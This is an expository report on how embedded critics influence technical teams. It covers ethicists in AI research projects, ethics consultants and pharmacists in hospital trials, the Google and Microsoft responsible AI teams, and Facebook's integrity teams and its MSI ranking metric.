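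But the ethicists were in a poor position to argue. The funders tied continued support to data collection targets, which the lead investigators were responsible for meeting. One interviewee said that a proposal for technical controls on data use was "off the table" because the lead investigator had already promised to make the data completely open. Money for ethics teams often came late. One team planned a council of community members to advise on data collection, but waited a year for the budget to set it up, and by then the collection had begun.

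If a funded project's ethics team had scored poorly in review, the agency could replace it with a high-scoring team from a failed proposal, and in some projects it did. The new team had to drop its own research plans and work with scientists who had not chosen it. Several interviewees described hostility towards ethics teams. Others said that ethicists mainly served as a resource, holding office hours or drafting legal documents when asked. An ethicist said that at one set of office hours, "rarely anybody came in with ethical questions, but technical ones."

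The researchers found participants partly by asking interviewees to suggest others, and ethicists were the largest group. People who feel ignored may underestimate their influence, and the people they suggest may feel the same way. However, the program officer also described ethics teams being replaced, so that finding does not rest only on the ethicists' accounts. Some interviewees reported better experiences. One said that a committed project leader made sure people listened to their views. Another described putting aside planned work to write a privacy statement before a data release. The statement could have mattered to patients, but it was not one of the team's required results and took time away from them.

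Separate funding probably helped the Munich team, since a lead investigator cannot delay a budget that belongs to someone else. But the team also had fewer institutions to deal with and several years to build trust, so funding alone may not explain why its experience differed from that of the American consortia. Some of the contrast may also come from who wrote the accounts, because the Munich team's members were describing their own project, while the American researchers were interviewing people about somebody else's.

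A publicly funded critic can also lose funding when the government changes. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated research grants focused on health equity and workforce diversity, including several for AI ethics initiatives.

### Ten years at the Center for Neurotechnology

The Center for Neurotechnology, a US research centre, avoided the problem of short tenure by including a dedicated ethics team in its research for ten years, according to an account by Tubig and colleagues cited by Moerenhout and colleagues. This shows that such a team can last a long time inside a technical centre, but it is much weaker evidence that the team changed any devices.

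Tubig and colleagues suggested evaluating the work by measures that scientists already use for themselves, such as grants, publications and careers. An ethicist who scores well on them is more likely to keep a job and the respect of scientific colleagues. Moerenhout and colleagues object that these measures do not assess how ethically sound the technology is.

*Closing the Loop With Cortical Sensing*, a paper on brain stimulation for people with tremor, covers research that was partly funded through the centre. Its list of contributions credits one author with advising on ethical considerations and helping to draft the sections about them. A count of publications would include this paper even if the ethicist's advice had not changed the stimulator.

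### Awareness, decisions and who reports them

Embedded researchers wrote much of the literature on embedded ethics, so it has the usual weakness of self-reports. They also report greater awareness more often than changed decisions. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that researchers doing this kind of work have reported little about its effects, especially on the technology.

Part of their answer is the data recorder, and another part is that roboticists and lawyers helped write the paper, so the ethicists and social scientists were not the only ones judging the collaboration. This is an improvement, though the two roboticists on the embedded team were paid from the team's grant and had spent years making the collaboration work. The paper also argues that learning is a result in its own right. Engineers who have helped run focus groups may give more attention to carers in their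 next project, after the ethicists have gone. Breuer and colleagues saw the clearest changes among the roboticists on their own team and call this tentative evidence.

Not all of these self-interested accounts are flattering. Viseu (2015), in *Caring for Nanotechnology*, draws on three years as the in-house social scientist at a nanotechnology facility at Cornell, and complains that institutions expect people in such posts to observe without disturbing the science. Disappointed critics can also be biased, but the mixture of positive and negative reports makes it unlikely that the whole literature is promotional.

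Moerenhout and colleagues want evaluators to judge both the collaboration and the finished technology against purpose-written criteria. They admit they have not worked out who the evaluators would be. They suggest making ethicists more independent by paying them through a grant or a central body and letting them publish their recommendations. Publication would also make it harder for a company to claim an ethicist's approval after ignoring the advice. None of the projects described here has tested the work of its ethicists in a randomised trial, as hospitals have done with ethics consultations.

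### Pairing the insider with an outsider

Even a well-funded ethicist could grow too fond of the team. Danil Mikhailov, who led a data science group at Wellcome, a large funder of health research, proposed a way to address this. His group's analysis informed Wellcome's funding decisions, so a biased algorithm could affect which research got money. In *A new method for ethical data science* (2019), he observed that people want to fit in, find it hard to criticise close colleagues and may adopt the group's thinking without realising it.

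Mikhailov proposed embedding a researcher with experience of both social science and software teams, whose explicit job would be to test the group's models for possible social effects. The researcher would work in the same short cycles as the programmers, give them provisional conclusions early enough to change the work, and revise those conclusions as the models changed. A second social scientist, outside the team, would then criticise the researcher's analysis. Mikhailov thought the plan needed an insider who knew the work and an outsider who was detached from it. He called the plan an experiment and said the group was not at all certain it would work.

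The outsider could notice if the insider's conclusions became milder while the evidence stayed the same. This resembles the safeguard that Charnock and colleagues later recommended for long assessments inside AI companies. But an outsider who sees only the insider's analysis cannot notice what it leaves out. To find omissions, the outsider would need to look at some of the data or talk to the programmers directly, which takes time and requires the team's permission. Regular visits would help, as long as they were not so frequent that the outsider effectively joined the team.

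Pairing also helps only with the critic's judgement. The ethicists in the American consortia already had plenty of objections, and an outside colleague who agreed with them could not have released the budget for the community council before data collection began.

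## Ethics consultants and pharmacists on hospital teams

Hospitals have run controlled tests of what happens when a specialist joins a treating team and questions its decisions. The main tests took place in intensive care, where ventilators and other machines keep very ill patients alive. Ethics consultants help when people disagree about whether to continue such treatment, and pharmacists check the drugs that doctors order. The evidence that pharmacists prevent harm is much stronger than that for ethics consultants, but pharmacists have an easier job because they want the same thing as the doctors they correct.

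### Consultations when people disagreed

In 2003, Lawrence Schneiderman, of the University of California, San Diego, and colleagues published a randomised trial of ethics consultation in the medical journal JAMA. They enrolled 551 adults in intensive care at seven American hospitals. Relias Media's *Benefits of Ethics Consultation When Life-Sustaining Treatments are Unlikely to be Beneficial*, a summary and commentary for doctors, describes the procedure. Nurses looked for patients whose treatment was causing a conflict over values, or soon would. For example, staff might disagree about whether aggressive treatment was futile, or relatives about who should decide for the patient. A computer then randomly assigned each patient to be offered a consultation or to receive usual care.

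If the patient's doctor agreed, the consultant identified the ethical problem, set out several options for the people involved and wrote a note in the patient's record. The consultant also offered a follow-up meeting. These consultants came for particular cases, so they were less embedded than the ethicists on the Munich AI projects.

Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group had spent about three fewer days there, 1.4 fewer days in intensive care and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. The difference in days of artificial feeding was smaller and could have been due to chance. Schneiderman and colleagues concluded that consultations reduced treatment that was unlikely to help, without affecting the death rate.

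Of the 278 patients randomly assigned to the consultation group, 211 (76 percent) received a consultation. So did 77 of the 273 assigned to usual care (28 percent), because any member of staff could still request one. The researchers analyzed patients in their original groups, which probably made consultations look less effective than they were. If the offer mattered only when a consultation followed, and consultation rates were similar among the patients who died, then each additional consultation shortened intensive care by about 1.44 / (0.76 − 0.28) = 3 days.

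Counting days only for patients who died is a bigger problem. The trial randomly assigned which patients were offered a consultation, but the patients who died were not a randomly chosen group. If a consultation led a family to stop treating someone who would otherwise have gone home, that patient's short stay would lower the consultation group's average even if nobody else's treatment changed. In the consultation group, 63 percent of patients died, compared with 58 percent in the usual-care group. The difference was not statistically significant, but Uday Nanavaty, the doctor who wrote the Relias Media commentary, pointed out that it might have been in a larger trial.

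*Ethical case interventions for adult patients*, a Cochrane review of four randomised trials, pooled the data on deaths and estimated that the risk of dying was 10 percent higher with ethics consultation (plausible range 1 percent lower to 23 percent higher). Even a clear increase would not have surprised the reviewers, since these consultations are often about limiting treatment and some patients want to die without intensive care. They also doubted that all treatment before a death should be called "non-beneficial", because patients may have wanted some of it. Nobody can tell whether the shorter stays were good for patients without knowing what those patients wanted.

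In the 2003 trial, 92 percent of staff and 87 percent of patients and relatives rated the consultations helpful, though more than a quarter of each group also found them stressful. 81 percent of staff agreed with the decision reached, compared with 72 percent of families.

### Consultations for everyone

In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey, Schneiderman and colleagues (2013) tested whether an ethicist could do more by getting involved before a conflict began. They randomised 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. The ethicist visited everyone in the intervention group, asked about the values of the patient and family, looked for open or hidden conflicts, and followed the patient until discharge.

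| Among patients who died | 2003 trial: consultation offered | 2003 trial: usual care | San Francisco: ethicist | San Francisco: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 | 23 | 21 |
| Days in intensive care | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Days of artificial feeding and hydration | 7.4 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 15.9 |

The 2003 figures are means and the San Francisco figures are medians, so they can be compared only within each trial. In San Francisco, the ethicist made no significant difference to any of these outcomes or to costs. Among patients and relatives, 75 percent of the ethicist's group rated the care highly, compared with 84 percent of the usual-care group. This difference could also be due to chance, but the Cochrane reviewers suggest that a hospital-run ethics service may lean towards satisfying hospital staff.

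The most likely reason for the different results is that the 2003 trial selected patients whose care was in dispute. An ethicist has nothing to resolve when a family already agrees with the doctors. But only 108 patients died in the San Francisco trial, compared with 329 in the 2003 trial, so it could have been too small to detect a benefit of a day or two. The 2003 result may also have been partly luck. The Cochrane reviewers calculated that the effect on time in intensive care in that trial could plausibly range from 3.4 fewer days to half a day more.

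If the selection of patients explains the difference, it complicates McLennan and colleagues' case for having an ethicist always present. In the 2003 trial, nurses routinely looked for conflicts, and the ethicist came when they found one. An AI team could copy this arrangement, provided the people looking for conflicts could recognize them and did not need the project leader's permission to call the ethicist.

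### What later reviews add

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about ethics consultation, depending on which studies they accepted. Au, Couillard and colleagues (2018), in *Outcomes of Ethics Consultations in Adult ICUs*, reviewed 16 studies and found that consultations shortened intensive care by an average of 4.7 days. They also found that people reached agreement more often, but the estimate was very imprecise. The Cochrane reviewers accepted only four trials and rated the certainty of all the evidence as very low. None of those trials directly measured what the reviewers most wanted to know, such as whether staff felt less moral distress or patients had more say.

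The best evidence that ethics consultants help people agree comes from a trial in Taiwan with 62 patients, in which staff could request a consultation. Five of the 33 cases in the consultation group ended without consensus, compared with 22 of the 29 in usual care. The difference is large, but the trial was small and its measure of consensus was untested.

*The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 trials of ways to involve patients and families in decisions, including the 2003 and San Francisco trials. It found no effect on deaths or on the quality of decisions. Among patients who died, stays in intensive care were slightly shorter with these interventions, but Wang and colleagues think the difference may not matter in practice. The estimate for those stays also omits the San Francisco trial, which found no difference.

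### A pharmacist on the rounds

*Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999), by Harvard health policy researcher Lucian Leape and colleagues, describes a study of a senior pharmacist who joined intensive care doctors on their rounds at Massachusetts General Hospital. The pharmacist then stayed on the unit for the morning to answer questions and was on call for the rest of the day. The researchers searched the records of randomly chosen patients for preventable injuries caused by errors in ordering drugs. They compared the unit with a coronary care unit that had no pharmacist on rounds, but they did not choose at random which unit got the pharmacist.

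| Preventable injuries per 1,000 patient-days | Before (1993) | After (1994–95) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with the pharmacist | 10.4 | 3.5 | −6.9 |
| Comparison unit | 10.9 | 12.4 | +1.5 |

A patient-day is one day that one patient spends on the unit. The rate on the pharmacist's unit fell by 6.9 / 10.4, or 66 percent. Allowing for the small rise on the other unit gives an estimated effect of

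(3.5 − 10.4) − (12.4 − 10.9) = −8.4

injuries per 1,000 patient-days. A full ten-bed unit takes 100 days to reach 1,000 patient-days, so the pharmacist would prevent about one injury there every 12 days. The pharmacist made 366 recommendations about drug orders, and doctors accepted 362 of them, or 99 percent.

The two units treated different kinds of patients, and more than a year passed between the two periods, so the units might have changed differently even without the pharmacist. The study also had only one unit per group, so it would not meet Cochrane EPOC's minimum of two sites per group. Still, the fall was large, and the comparison unit showed no similar improvement.

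Other hospitals have reported similar results. Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* describes a study on a general ward in Detroit, where preventable injuries were 78 percent lower with a pharmacist on rounds and doctors accepted 147 of 150 suggestions. But the pharmacist's ward had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so extra staffing may explain some of the benefit. Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues (2010), in *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit*, also found fewer prescribing errors and less harm. A 2019 meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues linked having a pharmacist on the critical care team to about 20 percent lower odds of death. Units that can afford a pharmacist may be better staffed in other ways, so the link with deaths is less convincing than the fall in drug injuries.

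Some of the benefit does not depend on attending rounds. *A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* followed a surgical intensive care unit through three phases. Errors affected 14.1 percent of monitored medications at first, 5.1 percent once a pharmacist reviewed the medications, and 3.3 percent when the pharmacist also joined rounds. Most of the improvement came before the pharmacist joined rounds, and the rounds may not explain all of the rest, because errors were already falling during the second phase as staff learned.

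Giving doctors advice in person seems to make them more likely to take it. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a systematic review, includes a Taiwanese hospital where doctors accepted 89 percent of the recommendations pharmacists made face to face, up from 65 percent when the recommendations were written.

### Why the pharmacist's effect was easier to measure

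The pharmacist had the narrow task of checking whether each order was right for the patient. Doctors also had good reason to trust the pharmacist's expertise. Leape told the Harvard Gazette (2000) that doctors spend 5 percent of their time thinking about drugs. According to *Outcomes-Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999), earlier research had found that prescribing errors mostly happened because doctors lacked information when they wrote the order. A pharmacist on the round could supply that information before the doctor finalized the order. Drug injuries were also common enough to count, and everyone agreed that they were bad for patients.

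Ethics consultants also often advise before a decision, but their task is broader and their success is harder to define. A shorter hospital stay, for example, may mean that the patient was spared useless treatment or that the family gave up too soon. Satisfaction is easier to measure, but Ellen Fox, an ethics consultant quoted in *Ethicists Have More Evidence That Consults Are Effective, But Outcomes Inconsistent* (2018), warns that relying on such easy measures can create perverse incentives.

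Early information may not be enough to change decisions that depend on judgement. *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* describes an Australian trial in which researchers notified 14 clinical teams about older patients who might be near death and at risk of receiving treatment that would not help them. The notifications did not reduce admissions to intensive care. Nobody joined the teams to discuss the cases, so the trial did not test whether adding a person would work better.

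### Checkers and critics

A pharmacist who corrects a dose shares the team's goal of treating the patient with the right dose, so the doctor loses almost nothing by accepting the correction. A critic who disputes the team's goal might ask whether it should be giving the treatment at all. To agree, the team may have to give up something it wants or admit that weeks of work were a mistake.

The pharmacist's 99 percent acceptance rate is therefore a poor target for a critic who questions an AI project's purpose, because the critic could reach it most easily by proposing only changes that are easy for the team to make.

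Ethics consultants in hospitals fall somewhere between the two roles. A doctor's commentary, *Ethics consults the talking cure*, describes them as "communication facilitators, staff mediators, and issue clarifiers". In the 2003 trial, they usually entered existing disputes, so they could help without opposing the whole team. The treating doctor could also refuse the consultation. Ethicists who oppose clinicians may be less welcome. In *High intensity end of life care remains the default at hospitals*, respondents complained that ethics committees and administrators sometimes undermined attempts to scale back treatment.

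A trial at Ghent University Hospital shows how hard it can be to get staff to question the purpose of treatment. *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024) describes how one psychologist observed team meetings and gave feedback to the doctor in charge, while another coached doctors individually. Doctors and nurses could anonymously flag patients they thought were receiving excessive treatment. The researchers needed 605 such patients for their main analysis, but staff identified only 125 out of 7,254. The most common explanation was fading attention, but 44 percent of nurses and 28 percent of doctors also cited fear of blaming doctors.

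The coaching may still have changed decisions. Written orders not to intubate or resuscitate rose from 1.9 to 3.4 percent of all patients. The researchers added this analysis after too few flagged patients were available. Staff ratings of the ethical climate barely changed overall, and ratings of mutual respect fell. Benoit and colleagues suggest that the coaching made people more aware of ethical problems without giving nurses a real part in the decisions, and they recommend coaching whole teams.

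The same person can be both a checker and a critic. An ethicist on an AI team might find an error in the training data one week and question whether anyone should use the product the next. Being right about the data could make colleagues more willing to listen to the ethicist on the larger question, or it could lead the company to value the ethicist only for finding errors.

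## Responsible AI teams at Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft each employed a well-known team to question how the company built AI. Google parted with the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the winter of 2020–21, and Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023. Unlike the Munich ethicists, who had their own grant, these critics were paid by the company whose work they criticised. Delays were also a bigger problem than in Munich, because Google and Microsoft were racing to put AI into products that millions of people would use.

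### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

The Ethical AI team was mainly a research group, so it influenced others largely by publishing. Gebru and Mitchell helped invent the model card, a short document that states what an AI model is for, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. Google reviewed its employees' research before publication, and its quarrel with the team began with one of these reviews.

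In late 2020 Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and other colleagues submitted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to an academic conference. They argued that ever-larger language models use a lot of energy and absorb prejudices from more internet text than anyone can properly check. They also argued that the models can produce fluent sentences without understanding them, as a parrot does, and that readers may mistake the fluency for understanding. Google was developing such models and already used one in its search engine.

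Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that the company tell her who had objected, and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In early December Google told her that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that the company fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had reached internal reviewers a day before the conference deadline, although they needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues answered that reviewers had often approved papers at short notice and normally checked for company secrets, not for omitted research.

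Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company in breach of its rules. Mitchell had been searching her records for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

Google's stated reasons could be accurate without being the whole explanation, since an employer can hold a troublesome employee to a rule that it overlooks for everyone else. To settle this, an outsider would need to know how Google treated other late papers and other people who copied files. Platformer's newsletter article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which mentions the Google dispute as a precedent, reports that several more of the department's leaders left in the uproar and that Google lost credibility on responsible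 AI.

Google lost its critics but did not stop their paper, which came out in March 2021. Their methods also remained in use, and Deng and colleagues list model cards among the kinds of documentation that AI developers have increasingly adopted. But the dispute was about the right to publish, so it provides little evidence about whether the team could change a product.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

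Microsoft's Ethics and Society team worked more closely with product groups. It helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles and rules, which a separate Office of Responsible AI wrote. A former member told Platformer that people would read the principles and not know how they applied. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them during development. In 2020 the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers.

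A reorganisation in October 2022 left the Microsoft team with about seven people. John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told them that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the company's harmful effects on society. Montgomery refused, but he said the team was "evolving" and that more of its work would happen inside product teams. Most members moved to other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed struggled to carry out their plans with so few people, and on 6 March 2023 Montgomery told them the company was eliminating the team after all.

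Microsoft replied that it had spent six years increasing the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its principles into practice. The closure was part of 10,000 layoffs across the company. Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) noted that other big technology companies were cutting jobs too, so Microsoft was not necessarily punishing the team for its criticism. But Montgomery had attributed the earlier cut to the rush to release OpenAI's models, in a meeting that Platformer had a recording of.

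The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) supports the company's claim about growth, using Microsoft's own figures for 2023, the year of the closure. More than half of the 400 worked on responsible AI full-time. The additions included existing employees as well as new hires, so part of the increase may have come from giving current staff new duties.

Moving critics into product teams could embed them more deeply, since they would see more of the work, but they would also be more likely to answer to a manager whose success depended on launching on time. A central team could compare products and object to one without asking that product's manager for permission. Microsoft may have gained critics while losing some of their independence, and it is impossible to tell from a headcount which change mattered more.

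### The warning about the image generator

In 2022 the Ethics and Society team tested Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written requests. The team found that a request naming only an artist and a medium, such as painting or photography, could produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. It warned in a memo that this could harm the artists and Microsoft's brand. The team also doubted that users should own such images outright, as OpenAI's new terms allowed, and thought that few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work.

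The memo proposed blocking requests that named living artists and creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's real work when someone searched for their name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a few countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

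Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft could have rejected the two proposals and changed something else. In that case the team noticed a problem and probably influenced the product a little, but failed to get the changes it considered important. It is unclear how much those changes would have helped artists. People can describe a style without naming an artist, and blocking living artists' names would not have addressed how OpenAI trained the model.

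The worry was at least realistic. In February 2023, Getty Images sued Stability AI, maker of a competing image generator, and accused it of using more than 12 million pictures without permission.

### How policy separates from practice

Organisational researchers call the split between Microsoft's principles and the people who applied them "decoupling". The term means that an organisation adopts a policy to satisfy outsiders while its daily work or its results stay much the same. Staff may not follow the policy, as when a company announces a fairness review and never holds one. They may also follow it faithfully without achieving its purpose, for example if the company holds every review but releases the same products anyway.

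In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied AI ethics work in technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and interviewed 25. Of those, 21 worked or had worked on responsible AI, and the other four worked on machine learning without focusing on responsible AI. One of the researchers worked at Google.

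Most ethics staff said their colleagues were agreeable, and few described engineers who did not care about harm. Their main difficulty was that nobody senior would take responsibility for delaying a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their success depended on releasing products. These managers often consulted the ethics staff after engineers had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the launch date. Managers sometimes refused the ethics team's requests for a delay, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the research, *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023).

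Companies also rewarded what they could measure. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to show that slowing harmful activity would save more money than it lost. The company lacked the data to calculate this, so it kept pursuing engagement, a priority that Facebook's integrity staff also faced. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation broke relationships that ethics staff had built and removed people who remembered what the team had already tried.

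Some product managers did not know that an ethics team existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of one at their company. Six replied, and only one had. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a policy might have no effect on a product because the product manager doesn't know about the ethics team.

### What worked, and what it cost

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) looked more closely at how ethics staff got product teams to act. They interviewed 26 people from eight American companies between February and July 2023. The two studies describe largely the same tactics.

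| Tactic | What staff gained | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building personal ties | News of products under development, and teams willing to cooperate | Time away from testing, and uneven coverage, because the teams that cared most got the most help |
| Presenting ethics as product quality | The cooperation of engineers who wanted a better product | Little attention to harms that affected few users or that the company profited from |
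| Presenting ethics as legal risk | Support from lawyers, who could overrule executives | Less work on problems that no law covered |
| Responding to a crisis | Brief authority to change a product | Hurried repairs, after the harm or embarrassment had already happened |

Building personal ties took patience. A Trust and Safety employee would find out who had the most influence in a product team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another ethics worker said she had to ask engineers for help, but not too often.

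A doctoral student who had worked at several companies rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works well for faults that annoy many customers, such as a chatbot that makes things up, but badly when the harmless version of a product would be less popular. Describing ethical concerns as product quality can also change what the critic notices. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees did this to win support, but others sincerely equated ethical AI with a consistent experience for users. That view might be reasonable, but capture could produce the same view, and an interviewer who meets someone once cannot tell the difference.

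Legal risk was the strongest argument for responsible AI work. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. But when teams moved towards compliance, work on explaining AI decisions and giving users more control suffered. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "just virtually no way" to get work done if it wasn't tied to a legal risk and made the product perform much worse.

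The ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. One team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to compare product versions, but a member said that getting people to act on it was a separate challenge. Many interviewees knew little about how product teams made their final decisions, so they could not reliably say what difference they had made.

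They could still describe some changes. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product. The product team refused to limit a feature it wanted to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. Elsewhere, an engineer's method for separating types of sensitive content during elections and public unrest grew into a broader project. One company hurriedly added a list of forbidden words before public demonstrations of new products, but the list broke other systems.

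Critics also faced personal risks. The Trust and Safety employee left a previous company, where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who would find a serious fault just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without protection. Several people told Ali and colleagues that the risk was greater for women of colour and others from marginalised groups, and many cited Gebru as evidence. Safety researchers at AI companies later faced similar choices about whether to speak out.

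### Where the companies stand in 2025 and 2026

These interviews describe companies before or during the first rush to release chatbots, when many ethics teams were new and layoffs were common. Deng and colleagues' review, which covers studies published up to August 2025, suggests that the work has since become more professional. Until about 2022, employees who tested AI for unfairness often did so on their own initiative or after a scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe more dedicated jobs and more regular testing, and some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

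Much of this apparent trend comes from comparing different people at different companies. But one study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought people were taking AI ethics more seriously. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research and might be inclined to see progress in their industry. But they also report that more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, describe companies giving responsible AI work less priority than other AI development.

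For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed a wider group about who raises concerns and what happens next. The 217 respondents worked on software of all kinds, and most were not ethics specialists. The 123 who said their employer's software had ethical problems answered further questions.

| Question to those who saw ethical problems | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do you feel that your opinions on these problems are valued? | 75 of 123 said yes (61 percent) |
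| Could you intervene when you noticed a problem? | 30 of 121 said rarely or never (25 percent) |
| Did you give your view to senior colleagues? | 23 of 122 said rarely or never (19 percent) |
| Did your view influence the final product? | 31 of 116 said rarely or never (27 percent) |

This is more hopeful than what the interviews suggested. Perhaps an ordinary developer can fix a small problem without asking anyone, whereas an ethics specialist has to persuade another team. The people who spoke up more often also reported more influence, but they may have kept speaking up because others listened.

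Women were more likely than men to take concerns to senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that this changed the product. These findings seem to conflict with what Ali and colleagues heard about the risks to marginalised staff. But the two largest groups in the survey were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so differences between countries or employers could explain the results. Marginalised staff could also have influence and still face a greater risk when they use it.

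The scope of Microsoft's central responsible AI function has kept growing. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025), the executives in charge, wrote that customers wanted to know how the company had scaled up its programme. The Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team advises on high-risk products, and the news site DIGIT reported that 77 percent of the team's cases in 2024 concerned generative AI. The Ethics and Society team had also been turning to generative AI when Microsoft closed that team.

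Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. The company says the sensitive-use reviews bring in expertise earlier in development. About 30 percent of those cases came from employees who build custom systems for customers, so at least some builders brought their own work to reviewers. But the pre-release reviews averaged about ten per working day, and most of them probably feel more like a checkpoint than like having a critic on the team.

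Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025 describes how staff identify, measure and manage risks from research through to monitoring after launch. That same month, the company dropped the promise in its AI principles not to build AI for weapons. Reviewers who apply a company's principles can object only to what those principles rule out, and executives can change the principles.

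### Whether the teams were for show

Critics have accused such teams of "ethics washing", and they can point to events at both companies. Microsoft closed the team that showed engineers how to use its principles but kept the office that wrote them. Some of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that a company already knew about problems that made headlines after its generative AI release and had chosen not to fix them first. One applied scientist, whose company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major product three months before its launch and heard that the ethics team's findings did not matter.

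The charge that these teams exist only for appearances is still too simple. Such a team would not have won the restrictions on the generative AI product, and Microsoft itself says the image generator memo led to changes. Google probably would not have fought over a paper if it thought nobody would notice the researchers' opinions, though that shows only that it cared about its reputation. Ali and colleagues also reject the charge. They think ethics staff do change products, but inconsistently, because their success depends on which colleagues they happen to know and get along with.

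Few changes have been documented, and most of those were reported in anonymous interviews that outsiders cannot check. Companies probably keep successes secret as well as failures, since they have little reason to announce that an employee stopped them from releasing something harmful. Some changes are hard to attribute to a team. When Microsoft's Ethics and Society team closed, Gizmodo mentioned that the company had retreated from emotion recognition technology while the team still existed, but the timing does not show that the team persuaded the company to do so.

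The changes that ethics staff described were mostly inexpensive, legally prudent or good for the product. There is much weaker evidence that they could stop a profitable and lawful product. Microsoft's reviews could in principle provide better evidence than more interviews would, by showing how many of the 450 sensitive-use cases ended in a redesign, a delay or a refusal, and how often the product team had wanted to go ahead unchanged.

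## Facebook's integrity teams

The data scientists, engineers and researchers on Facebook's integrity teams tried to reduce misinformation, hate and spam. They could experiment on the product they were criticising, and they tested their ideas on real users' feeds before taking them to executives. Outsiders can follow many of the resulting decisions because Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on the Civic Integrity team, copied internal documents and disclosed them to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, put the total at more than 1,300 documents. The documents include advice that executives took as well as advice they rejected. But Haugen was gathering evidence against the company, so disputes may be overrepresented.

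### Working on the ranking system

Civic Integrity grew out of a team that built election-day reminders and other tools for voters. According to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg agreed to create it in 2018 but at first gave it no extra people. Before launching anything, integrity staff had to explain how it might affect growth and engagement (likes, comments, shares and similar actions).

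Much of their work concerned the News Feed. Facebook's software predicts how a user will respond to each available post, turns the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Integrity staff trained other software to recognise posts that were probably misinformation or abuse, and then "demoted" them by cutting their scores.

Halving a post's score worked badly on the most popular posts. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Half of a billion is still enough to put a post at the top of the feed, so the staff had good reason to look at what was pushing scores up.

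### The "meaningful social interactions" change

Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less in 2017 than before. That December, the company planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018. He said it would help people interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

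*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes how Facebook scored interactions with a post. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the people were to each other. Before that adjustment, a post with 200 likes would earn 200 points, while a post with 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 significant comments would earn 370 (20 + 50 + 300), even if all ten commenters were furious.

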